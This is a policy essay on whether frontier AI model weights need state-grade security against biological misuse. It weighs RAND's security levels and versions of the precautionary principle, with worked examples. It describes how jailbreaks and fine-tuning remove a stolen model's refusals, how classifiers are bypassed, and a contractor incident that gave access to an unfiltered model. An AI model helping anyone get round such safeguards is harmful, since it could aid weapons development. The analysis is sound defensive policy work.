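# Precaution, biological risk and state-grade security for AI model weights

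## Model weights, biological misuse and what security against states means

Model weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer runs a program that adjusts these numbers using vast amounts of text and other data until the model answers well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer's involvement. State-grade security means protection meant to prevent theft by well-resourced state agencies, such as the intelligence services of the most capable countries.

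Some people who work on AI risk want the most capable models to have state-grade security before anyone has proved that these models help people make biological weapons. They rely on some form of the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental and health policy that supports acting against serious harm while the evidence is incomplete. Critics reply that such heavy security creates its own risks, because it may slow safety research, increase secrecy and intensify races between developers.

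### What a thief gets

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024) that included interviews with 32 experts, most of them from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study concentrates on weights because they hold in one place everything that makes an advanced model expensive. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training. At 2024 prices, the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from them.

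Companies normally run the model on servers they control, where they keep the weights, and customers send it text and receive answers over the internet. Most protections against misuse sit somewhere along that route. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described its protections in a February 2026 *Risk Report*. It trains the models to refuse harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers read the models' inputs and outputs and block material that would help with a chemical or biological weapon. The company vets the customers it exempts from those blocks. It also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

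The model's refusals are the only safeguard a thief gets with the weights, and they are a weak defence on their own. Anthropic acknowledges that many publicly known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most current models when no classifier blocks them, and a thief can run the model without one. A thief can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it further on chosen examples, until it stops refusing. When customers fine-tune a hosted model, Anthropic filters their examples and tests whether the model has become more willing to do harm, but a thief faces neither check.

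A developer that hosts a model can also see how people use it and cut them off. Anthropic (2026) disrupted every cyber operation described in its September threat intelligence report and, where it saw fit, passed intelligence to the authorities. An incident from April 2026 better shows the value of this control. Contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which for roughly two weeks gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of this only from an outside tip. It then contained the access within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they could have kept using the model after Anthropic revoked the key.

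By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, which makes guarding any particular copy pointless. The debate about state-grade security therefore concerns models whose developers intend to keep the weights private.

### Novices with known agents, skilled teams with new ones

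Every safety framework from a frontier AI developer refers to biological risk, as Anthropic pointed out when it explained its own focus on the subject. The connection to biological weapons is not obvious, because large language models are general tools for writing and coding.

The reasoning is that making such a weapon is a long project with many places to get stuck. Anthropic names knowledge, skill and automation as the bottlenecks that a model might ease. A capable model can explain technical literature, help plan the work and suggest why something went wrong. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need this sort of guidance on dozens of questions over weeks, if not months. In defending its hosted models, it therefore worries most about jailbreaks that keep working across many questions, because a brief one is of little use for months of work. Someone with a private copy of the weights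 can use the model for as long as the project takes.

It is uncertain how much uplift models provide, meaning how much they raise a person's or group's ability to make a weapon compared with the other tools they have. Anthropic acknowledges significant uncertainty about the risk its models pose in practice. Its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, it does not know how skilled the likely attackers are, and experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that turns theory into a result.

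Discussions of biological uplift often conflate two kinds of help. One is help for people with little training who want to produce an agent that specialists already know. In the October 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic places its most powerful models among those that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential. It first adopted stronger safeguards against this risk in May 2025 as a precaution, when it could no longer rule it out.

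The other kind of help goes to people who already have expertise and money and want a weapon worse than any now known. Anthropic has in mind "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and it lists such help among the advances it is watching for. Its test for help with novel weapons now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at it.

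These two kinds of help involve different thieves. A novice is unlikely to break into a well-defended AI company, and would get stolen weights only if a more capable thief sold them, gave them away or lost control of them. A state with a weapons programme could steal the weights itself and give them to its own skilled team.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of security

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and abilities behind them. Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. RAND also defined a security level for each class, so a system at SL3, for example, should withstand an OC3 operation.

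| Level | What the system should stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Professional individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats (OC3) | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
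| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they rank highest |

State-grade security covers roughly SL4 and SL5, which differ considerably. The same agencies may carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations, but the top cyber nations can carry out an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year, whereas an OC5 operation is one of the few that such a state puts ahead of nearly everything else. SL5 is also defined more cautiously. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

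For each level, RAND's benchmark lists the minimum measures a system would probably need. At SL3, the developer reduces the number of people with access to the weights and requires them to use software that hinders copying. At SL4, the developer relies on hardware instead of software for protection at critical points, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At SL5, the developer keeps all weights outside production use on a network isolated from the outside world, with protection equivalent to that for top secret intelligence. The benchmarks include two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

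RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It said that developers needed further research before they could serve a model to customers under that level of protection, that a company wanting every SL5 measure would probably need help from the national security community, and that some of the work could take years.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some told RAND that the SL3 measures were already sufficient against every attacker. At the other, some held that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. State-grade security would cost little more than very good commercial practice if the first group is right, and would be unattainable at any price if the second is. Experts also disagreed about specific measures. Some thought weights could not be secure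 unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unjustified. Some considered limits on the rate of output cheap and highly effective, while others considered them both useless and crippling. The measures likely to reduce productivity and collaboration the most were the most controversial.

Better evidence might narrow these differences, but little of it is public. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. A count of publicly known breaches therefore understates what states can do, and outsiders cannot easily tell by how much.

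Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, counts security as state-proof if even a top-priority Chinese effort, one of the state's three most important cyberattacks in a given year, would have only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of stealing the weights within two years. Greenblatt treats this as roughly SL5, where the attacker may have the equivalent of a thousand experts, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, and up to $1 billion to spend on the one operation. A former security professional who debated this with Greenblatt thought this level of protection was unattainable for a file in constant use, and expected companies to reject the isolation it would require and settle for a weaker substitute. Greenblatt wanted SL5 because of concerns about AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which are separate from concerns about biology.

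### What developers' security sets out to stop in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that 11 developers' safety policies covered weight security by 2025. A policy can cover weight security without promising to keep states out, as Anthropic's documents make explicit.

Anthropic's current standard, ASL-3, covers most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* excludes state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if they have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. SL3 covers disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 requires less protection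 against insiders than SL3 does. Until May 2025, the insider exclusion named only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026).

The policy left out state programmes on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That reasoning covers a state's own use of the weights, but not the possibility that the state passes them on. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues separately that the company may miss even its narrower target, because some attackers within scope need neither a state's backing nor novel chains of unknown software flaws.

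Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, because the weights run to several terabytes and a slow copy gives defenders time to notice. A second employee must approve any request to access the weights, and staff devices run only pre-approved software. In April 2026 the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Fewer people and programs now have standing access to systems that hold weights, and the company's computing clusters block outbound traffic by default.

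In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic again excluded nation-state attackers from scope and stated that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the standard for security against them, according to a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because new data centres give attackers more places to try and every safeguard that makes the hosted model harder to misuse makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

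Work on the higher levels has begun with prototypes. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it might one day be a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers", but doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built trial environments to find out how much working in isolation would reduce productivity, but had not put the same effort into physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Its stated aim was still to give the weights a high degree of protection against "most attackers".

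Defending against states would require much more than the most explicit of these programmes now attempts, and RAND's experts could not agree on how much more. The biological risk is no better measured. In February 2026 Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and in August it raised that rating, though no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is. How much security does such an uncertain risk justify, given what the security costs?

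## The weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions of the precautionary principle

In *Precautions & nature* (2008), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein counted at least twenty definitions of the precautionary principle and found them incompatible with one another. The idea entered German environmental policy in the mid-1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it by the time of Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Supporters often cite asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

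### A harm, a state of knowledge and a response

The philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson identified three parts that most versions share. The harm condition specifies the damage an activity might do, the knowledge condition specifies how much one must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the third part is the required response. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, use these parts to show how much the usual formulations leave open.

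A version of the precautionary principle is stronger when its harm condition is broader, because more activities trigger it. A rule about any harm from a stolen model would cover models that could help with fraud or spam, while a rule about mass-casualty biological attacks would cover only models that could help with such an attack.

A lower knowledge condition also makes a version stronger. Under the lowest, a developer must act if nobody can exclude the harm. Anthropic came close to this when it adopted ASL-3. Under the highest, a developer must act only after experiments have demonstrated large uplift or an attack has occurred. Turner and Hartzell point out that a demanding knowledge condition defeats the principle's purpose, because it excludes the uncertain cases that people wanted the principle to cover.

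Responses range from funding research into alternatives to an outright ban. Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds, and each has a counterpart for AI models:

- Abstinence means giving up the activity, here by not training the model.
- Prevention makes the harm less likely, as weight security does.
- Mitigation reduces the harm while the activity continues. A developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data, so that a stolen copy is less useful.
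- Amelioration repairs the damage afterwards, for example through a vaccine programme that a government has planned in advance.

State-grade security is only one possible response to the danger. Someone could agree that the danger is serious and the evidence sufficient, and still prefer to spend the money on vaccines or not to train the model at all.

Because the parts of a precautionary principle vary independently, versions cannot always be ranked from weak to strong. If one rule requires a small study whenever harm is barely possible and another requires a ban once the evidence is good, neither is simply stronger. Two versions can be ranked when one is at least as demanding as the other on every part, as is true of the two best-known texts. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) concludes that it makes little sense to rank precautionary principles by strength at all, which goes too far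 in such cases.

Some philosophers and economists have tried to keep the evidence, the threat and the remedy in proportion. Alan Randall's general form of the principle calls for a remedy more potent than some level R when a threat is more serious than some level T and the evidence for it is stronger than some level E. Randall would accept weaker evidence when the remedy is likely to produce more evidence. Daniel Steel adds an efficiency condition, which requires choosing the least costly of the measures that a version of the principle can consistently recommend. If SL4 met a developer's safety target, Steel's condition would rule out paying for SL5.

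### Rio and Wingspread

The standard weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" measures against it. The measures must be "cost-effective", and states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities".

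This wording rules out only one argument against taking precautions. Turner and Hartzell observe that a person who takes no precautions still complies with it, provided they do not use scientific uncertainty as their excuse. A developer could refuse to build SL5 because of the price or because isolation would slow its work, but not solely because nobody had proved uplift. It could also rely on a prediction of what the evidence would show, as Anthropic did when it left state programmes out of its policy. Sunstein places principles this weak among those "to which no reasonable person could object".

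Much then depends on what "cost-effective" means. It commonly means either that a measure is the cheapest way to reach a given target, which someone must first choose, or that its benefits exceed its costs. The second meaning brings back the need to estimate how likely the harm is, which nobody can do well.

The standard strong version comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists, described in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Their statement applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious. Under the statement, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established some cause-and-effect relationships, and the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".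 The statement also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including no action.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an activity's proponents must show that it is safe up to some threshold, and the dispute is about where to put the threshold and what counts as proof. The encyclopedia calls it a common misconception that they must prove complete safety, though the Science and Environmental Health Network's statement that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness" might suggest this. The distinction matters for AI developers because their tests are too limited ever to prove with certainty that a model gives no uplift. They could, however, meet a standard set in advance, such as a trial in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it.

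The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri notes that reversing the burden of proof also affects the search for evidence, because proponents who must demonstrate safety have an incentive to gather information, while those given the benefit of the doubt may deliberately avoid it. Arcuri would divide the burden. Opponents should offer at least some evidence of serious harm, and proponents should supply information to win approval.

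The Wingspread statement does not say who must take the precautionary measures or who must pay for them. Turner and Hartzell consider assigning the duty to whoever carries out or contributes to the activity, but find "contributing" vague, since even a failure to regulate might count. For an AI model, the term might cover the company that trains it, a cloud provider that holds the weights and a government that declines to set rules. Dividing the costs is a practical problem because a company probably cannot reach SL5 without government help.

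The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 is stricter still, providing that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Sunstein objects that such strong forms forbid every course of action, including inaction, because each carries some risk.

### Rules for the worst case

A demanding principle becomes more manageable if it is reserved for catastrophes. The simplest version, which Manson calls the catastrophe principle, requires a precaution whenever an activity could possibly have a catastrophic effect, however thin the evidence. Manson compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. An old reply to Pascal is that some other god might punish people who believe out of caution. Likewise, any precaution could possibly lead to catastrophe itself. If bare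 possibility is enough, the principle gives a reason not to secure model weights as well as a reason to secure them.

Defenders of precaution therefore require that the threat be plausible. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster describes several forms of this requirement, including what Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Another philosopher, David Resnik, considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy, even if it seems very unlikely to happen.

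The best-known rule for choosing without probabilities is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes, but it gives absurd results if applied everywhere. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 in the first scenario and 6 in the second, while another yields 15 and 5. Maximin selects the first option because 6 is better than 5. But if the first scenario had a probability of 99 per cent, the options would be worth about 7 and 15 on average.

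Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, answered this in 2006 by limiting maximin to certain cases. Gardiner took the first three of the following conditions from John Rawls, the political philosopher, and the result is the "core" precautionary principle:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
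3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, or there would be little reason to settle for it. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where the buyer gives up a modest sum to rule out a ruinous loss. *There is no core to precaution* disputes that the principle matches people's intuitions about precaution and proposes that a collection of practices from navigation matches them better.

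Minimax regret is a rival to maximin. An option's regret in a state of the world is the difference between its result and the best result available in that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Applying it requires outcomes on a numerical scale, since a ranking does not show how large the differences are.

Maximin and minimax regret can recommend different actions, as an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson shows. A lake seems to be dying, and the authorities can add iron acetate, which harms animals that drink the water. Losing the lake counts as −12 and harming the animals as −5. Scientists disagree on whether the treatment would save the lake, whether the lake will recover anyway, or whether it will die regardless. The worst outcome of treatment is −17, if the lake dies and the animals are harmed too. The worst outcome of doing nothing is −12,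 so under maximin the authorities do nothing. But the largest regret from treating the lake is 5, and the largest regret from leaving it alone is 7, so under minimax regret they treat it. Hansson thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case, as maximin does. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo.

Sunstein accepts special precautions in two kinds of case, although he criticizes the general principle and is wary of maximin. His 2006 article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* sets out these cases, and his 2007 book *Worst-Case Scenarios* develops them.

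The catastrophic-harm principle has weaker and stronger forms. In the weaker form, regulators give full weight to the expected loss from a catastrophe even when its probability is low, because people tend to ignore unlikely disasters and politicians tend to put off costs. They also count the wider social damage that follows mass death. In stronger forms, regulators take more precaution than the expected loss alone would justify, as insurance, and may sometimes focus on eliminating the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities. In every form, they must consider the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates.

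The irreversible-harm principle rests on what economists call option value, the value of keeping options open. If a harm is permanent and regulators expect to learn more about it, they should be willing to pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. Sunstein adds that money spent on a precaution may also be irrecoverable, so irreversibility can be a reason for or against taking one.

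### A worked example

Suppose a developer must choose between ordinary security, roughly SL3, and state-grade security at SL5 without knowing whether its model gives large or negligible biological uplift. The following numbers are illustrative. A biological attack made with stolen weights would do 1,000 units of harm. If uplift is large, the chance of such an attack is 10 per cent under ordinary security and 3 per cent under state-grade security. If uplift is negligible, stolen weights add no biological risk. State-grade security causes a loss of 10 units in either case, including the loss from slower work. The first two columns of figures give the average result for each level of uplift.

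| Policy | Large uplift | Negligible uplift | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security | −100 | 0 | −100 | 60 |
| State-grade security | −40 | −10 | −40 | 10 |

To apply expected value, the developer needs a probability *p* that uplift is large. Its expected loss is 100*p* under ordinary security and 10 + 30*p* under state-grade security, so state-grade security is better when *p* is above 1/7, or about 14 per cent, and ordinary security is better below that. At 5 per cent the expected losses are 5 under ordinary security and 11.5 under state-grade security, and at 20 per cent they are 20 and 16.

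More generally, the developer should pay for the security when *p* exceeds C/B, where C is the cost of the security and B is the harm it would avert if uplift were large (here 10 and 70). The threshold would fall to 1.4 per cent if an attack did ten times as much harm, and rise to 29 per cent if the security cost twice as much.

Maximin favours state-grade security because its worst outcome is −40, compared with −100 for ordinary security. Minimax regret also favours it because its maximum regret is 10, compared with 60. Neither result depends on *p*, but minimax regret switches to ordinary security once the cost of state-grade security exceeds 35 units, and maximin switches once it exceeds 70. In a table with this structure, minimax regret amounts to assuming a 50 per cent chance of large uplift, and maximin amounts to assuming that large uplift is certain.

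The weak principle rules out choosing ordinary security merely because *p* is unknown, but it does not determine which row the developer should choose. If "cost-effective" means that benefits exceed costs, the developer still has to judge whether *p* is above or below 14 per cent.

Some positions lie between expected value and maximin. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes two reasons for giving bad scenarios extra weight. The first is ambiguity aversion, which leads a person who cannot assign a precise probability to act on the least favourable one in the plausible range. A developer that could say only that *p* lies between 2 and 20 per cent would act on 20 per cent and choose state-grade security, although it would choose ordinary security at the midpoint of 11 per cent. The second is risk avoidance, which can justify giving the worst outcomes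 extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

The maximin case for state-grade security is weaker than it looks, because each figure for large uplift is an average over whether an attack happens. A developer that knew no probabilities could not calculate those averages and would have to compare final outcomes. The worst outcome under state-grade security is that thieves succeed anyway and an attack follows, a loss of 1,010 units, compared with 1,000 under ordinary security. Maximin then favours ordinary security, for the same reason that it favoured leaving Hansson's lake untreated. Minimax regret still favours state-grade security, because the regret is 10 units for a wasted precaution and 990 for failing to prevent a preventable attack.

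A rule that Martin Peterson formulated in 2003 goes further and excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. With the level at −500, the developer could choose neither policy, because each leaves some chance of an attack. The developer would need another option, such as not training the model.

The irreversible-harm principle also adds an option that is not in the table. Suppose that one unit of preparation now would let the developer switch to state-grade security in a year, when it will know whether uplift is large, and that nobody steals the weights before then. If *p* is 10 per cent, preparing has an expected loss of 5, made up of one unit for the preparation and 4 from the 10 per cent chance of losing 40. Ordinary security without preparation has an expected loss of 10, and full state-grade security now has one of 13. Preparing is therefore the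 best option, even though adopting state-grade security now is the worst. The advantage would shrink if theft during the year were likely or if the year's research did little to show whether uplift is large.

### What each version requires for model weights

The versions translate into distinct claims about weight security.

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Weak (Rio) | If stolen weights threaten serious or irreversible biological harm, nobody may cite the lack of proof of uplift as a reason to postpone cost-effective security. |
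| Strong (Wingspread) | If a model might give large uplift, its developer must keep the weights under state-grade security until it shows, to an agreed standard, that the model is safe without it. |
| Core (Gardiner) | The developer must choose state-grade security if probabilities are unreliable, an attack with stolen weights is realistic, ordinary security risks an unacceptable outcome, and state-grade security guarantees an acceptable one at a cost that matters comparatively little. |
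| Catastrophic harm (Sunstein) | The developer must count the full expected loss from a mass-casualty attack, however unlikely, and should pay an extra margin for protection where the costs and new risks allow. |
| Irreversible harm (Sunstein) | Because nobody can recall stolen weights, the developer should pay now for work that keeps state-grade security available while it learns more. |

The strong claim goes beyond Wingspread, which calls for precautionary measures without naming any. Anyone who uses Wingspread to justify SL5 must also show that lesser security would not be enough and that a different response, such as removing dangerous training data, would not work better.

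Gardiner's principle only partly fits this case. The probabilities are unreliable, as the disagreement among RAND's experts suggests, and few people would call a mass-casualty attack acceptable. But state-grade security does not guarantee that such an attack will be prevented. Some top-priority operations would succeed even at SL5, so it provides weaker assurance than the insurance example does.

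The condition about forgone gains can also be disputed. Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that reading, a developer's lost revenue would hardly count against the danger of a pandemic. Lost safety research or delayed medicines are harder to dismiss, because they too may lead to deaths.

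## The weak precautionary case: start building the security before the risk is proved

People who hold the weak precautionary view of weight security accept that nobody has proved large biological uplift. They argue that developers and governments should begin work on state-grade security anyway, because the work takes years and may not be finished in time if it waits for proof. They want measures in proportion to the danger as it now appears, rather than SL5 around every model today, and they expect to tighten or relax them as the evidence changes.

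Most of the detailed proposals were written with dangers other than biological risk in mind. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant chiefly for a company close to automating AI research. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* focuses on the AI systems on which American defence and industry increasingly depend. Their findings about building times also apply to biological risk, since the same facilities would guard the same weights. Their reasons for thinking the effort worthwhile apply less easily, so anyone who wants SL5 because of biology has to estimate the benefit separately.

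### Lead times and the cost of waiting

Some parts of SL5 take a long time to put in place. AI chips can protect the weights even from the computer that hosts them only if chip makers design that protection in before manufacturing starts, so developers have to ask for it years ahead. Rooms that stop electromagnetic signals from leaking need shielding in their walls. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues concluded that companies wanting the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 had to start at once. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, thought the United States would be "years away" from protecting its AI systems against hostile states even if its security depended on those systems tomorrow, and proposed a programme of two to three years. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) hoped to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years and guessed that the effort was already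 "probably about three years late".

These estimates come from people who are campaigning for the work, and nobody has yet built an SL5 facility for frontier AI, so three years is a planning figure. Known progress so far gives little reason to expect anything faster. In 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

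A hypothetical example illustrates the argument from lead time. Suppose that state-grade security takes three years to build, that a developer will need it three years from now, and that convincing evidence of uplift will arrive one year before the need. A developer that starts now finishes on time, but one that waits for the evidence starts in two years and finishes in five, which leaves its weights exposed for two years. The period of exposure equals the building time minus the warning time, or zero if the warning is at least as long as the building time.

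Suppose again that an attack does 1,000 units of harm and that the security costs 10. If uplift turns out to be large, each year without state-grade security adds 2 percentage points to the chance of an attack. That is 20 units of expected harm a year, or 40 over the two-year gap. The developer that waited must then buy the security as well, which brings the total cost to 50. If uplift turns out to be negligible, the gap does no harm and the developer never has to buy the security. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of large uplift. Building now costs 10 in either case, so it is the better choice when *p* is above 20 per cent.

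Design work and prototypes come before construction and cost less, so a developer that starts now can still stop before spending most of the money. If the first two years take 3 of the 10 units, the developer can review the evidence in year two and spend the remaining 7 only if uplift is large. Its expected cost is then 3 + 7*p*, which is lower than the cost of waiting when *p* is above about 7 per cent.

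| Chance of large uplift | Wait for evidence | Start now and finish regardless | Start now and review in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 10 | 3.35 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 10 | 4.75 |

The thresholds depend heavily on the yearly risk, which nobody knows. If each year of exposure added only half a percentage point to the chance of an attack, *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent to justify the full programme and 23 per cent to justify the version with a review. A long warning would weaken the case further. If convincing evidence came three years before the security was needed, waiting for it would add no risk.

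The gap is worse in reality than in the example, for two reasons. A thief who copies the weights in year four still has them in year ten, so the harm from a theft can continue long after the developer has finished its defences. The need for those defences may also have arrived already. Anthropic now counts its most powerful models among those that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and if that is right, it is in the gap today. Starting now would shorten the exposure but not prevent it, and each year of delay would lengthen it by a year. The developer could close the gap entirely by holding its model back until the security is ready, but that is what the strong view requires.

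### Anthropic's activation of ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic took precautions of this kind when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below that threshold not to need them. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done somewhat better than earlier models on test tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It decided to apply the safeguards to its next leading model whether or not it had shown by then that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the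 safeguards ready before they were required and expected to need practice in getting them right.

When Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out" the need for ASL-3, it meant that its tests had not placed Claude Opus 4 clearly below the threshold, not that they had placed it above. The company's policy therefore required the higher standard, which applied unless Anthropic had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. This rule goes further than the Rio principle, which does not itself oblige anyone to act.

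Anthropic did have some evidence of risk. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model of the same generation, improved more modestly, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next standard up, for Claude Opus 4. It kept testing that model after the release and reserved the right to remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold.

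ASL-3 had separate safeguards for the hosted model and the weights. For the hosted model, Anthropic added classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons, and paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that worked across many questions. It had tested an earlier version of the classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got through all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). The answers people extracted were usually less detailed than those of an unguarded model, which someone who stole the weights could run without having to get past the classifiers.

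Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal the weights. The previous standard, ASL-2, had required only a system that could probably stop most opportunistic attackers. The company introduced more than 100 new controls, many of them established practice at other security-conscious firms, and required equivalent ones from the outside companies that host its models. It had expected security and related work to need 5 to 10 per cent of its staff, and reported 5.2 per cent. The limits on outgoing data were still preliminary, and Anthropic expected to lower them "over time" until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on isolated networks.

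State programmes aimed at Anthropic and insiders who can get access to the weights were excluded from the start, even though those insiders are the employees best placed to steal them. Terrorist groups were within scope, as were state programmes that target many organisations without singling out the company.

Anthropic built ASL-3 around novices and did not present it as state-grade security. It considered whether a more capable thief might steal the weights and make an unguarded version widely available, but thought this unlikely because the theft would be hard and the thief would have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. That reasoning is sound for a model offered openly on the internet, but it doesn't cover a state that gives a private copy to a group it supports, because there would be no public release for Anthropic to notice.

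The episode is a better precedent for starting early than for SL5. Anthropic settled on the safeguards after one model and had them working for the next. They used about a twentieth of its staff and some extra computing, and it could switch many of them off again. A developer could not build shielded data centres that quickly or reverse the decision as easily.

### Proposals that buy an option

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, tries to make state-grade security more like ASL-3 in this respect. It wants companies to do the slow work in advance so that they can activate SL5 soon after deciding they need it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, set a target of three to six months from that decision. The standard of March 2026 allows six. In the example above, the evidence arrives a year before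 the need, so a developer that could activate SL5 in six months would have no gap. The institute thinks companies on their present course are unlikely to reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

Version 0.1 of the standard contains 43 controls in ten families, written as additions to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. Thiergart and colleagues prioritised the items with the longest lead times: buildings, chips and personnel. SL5 will also need many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security standards, but they left these for later versions.

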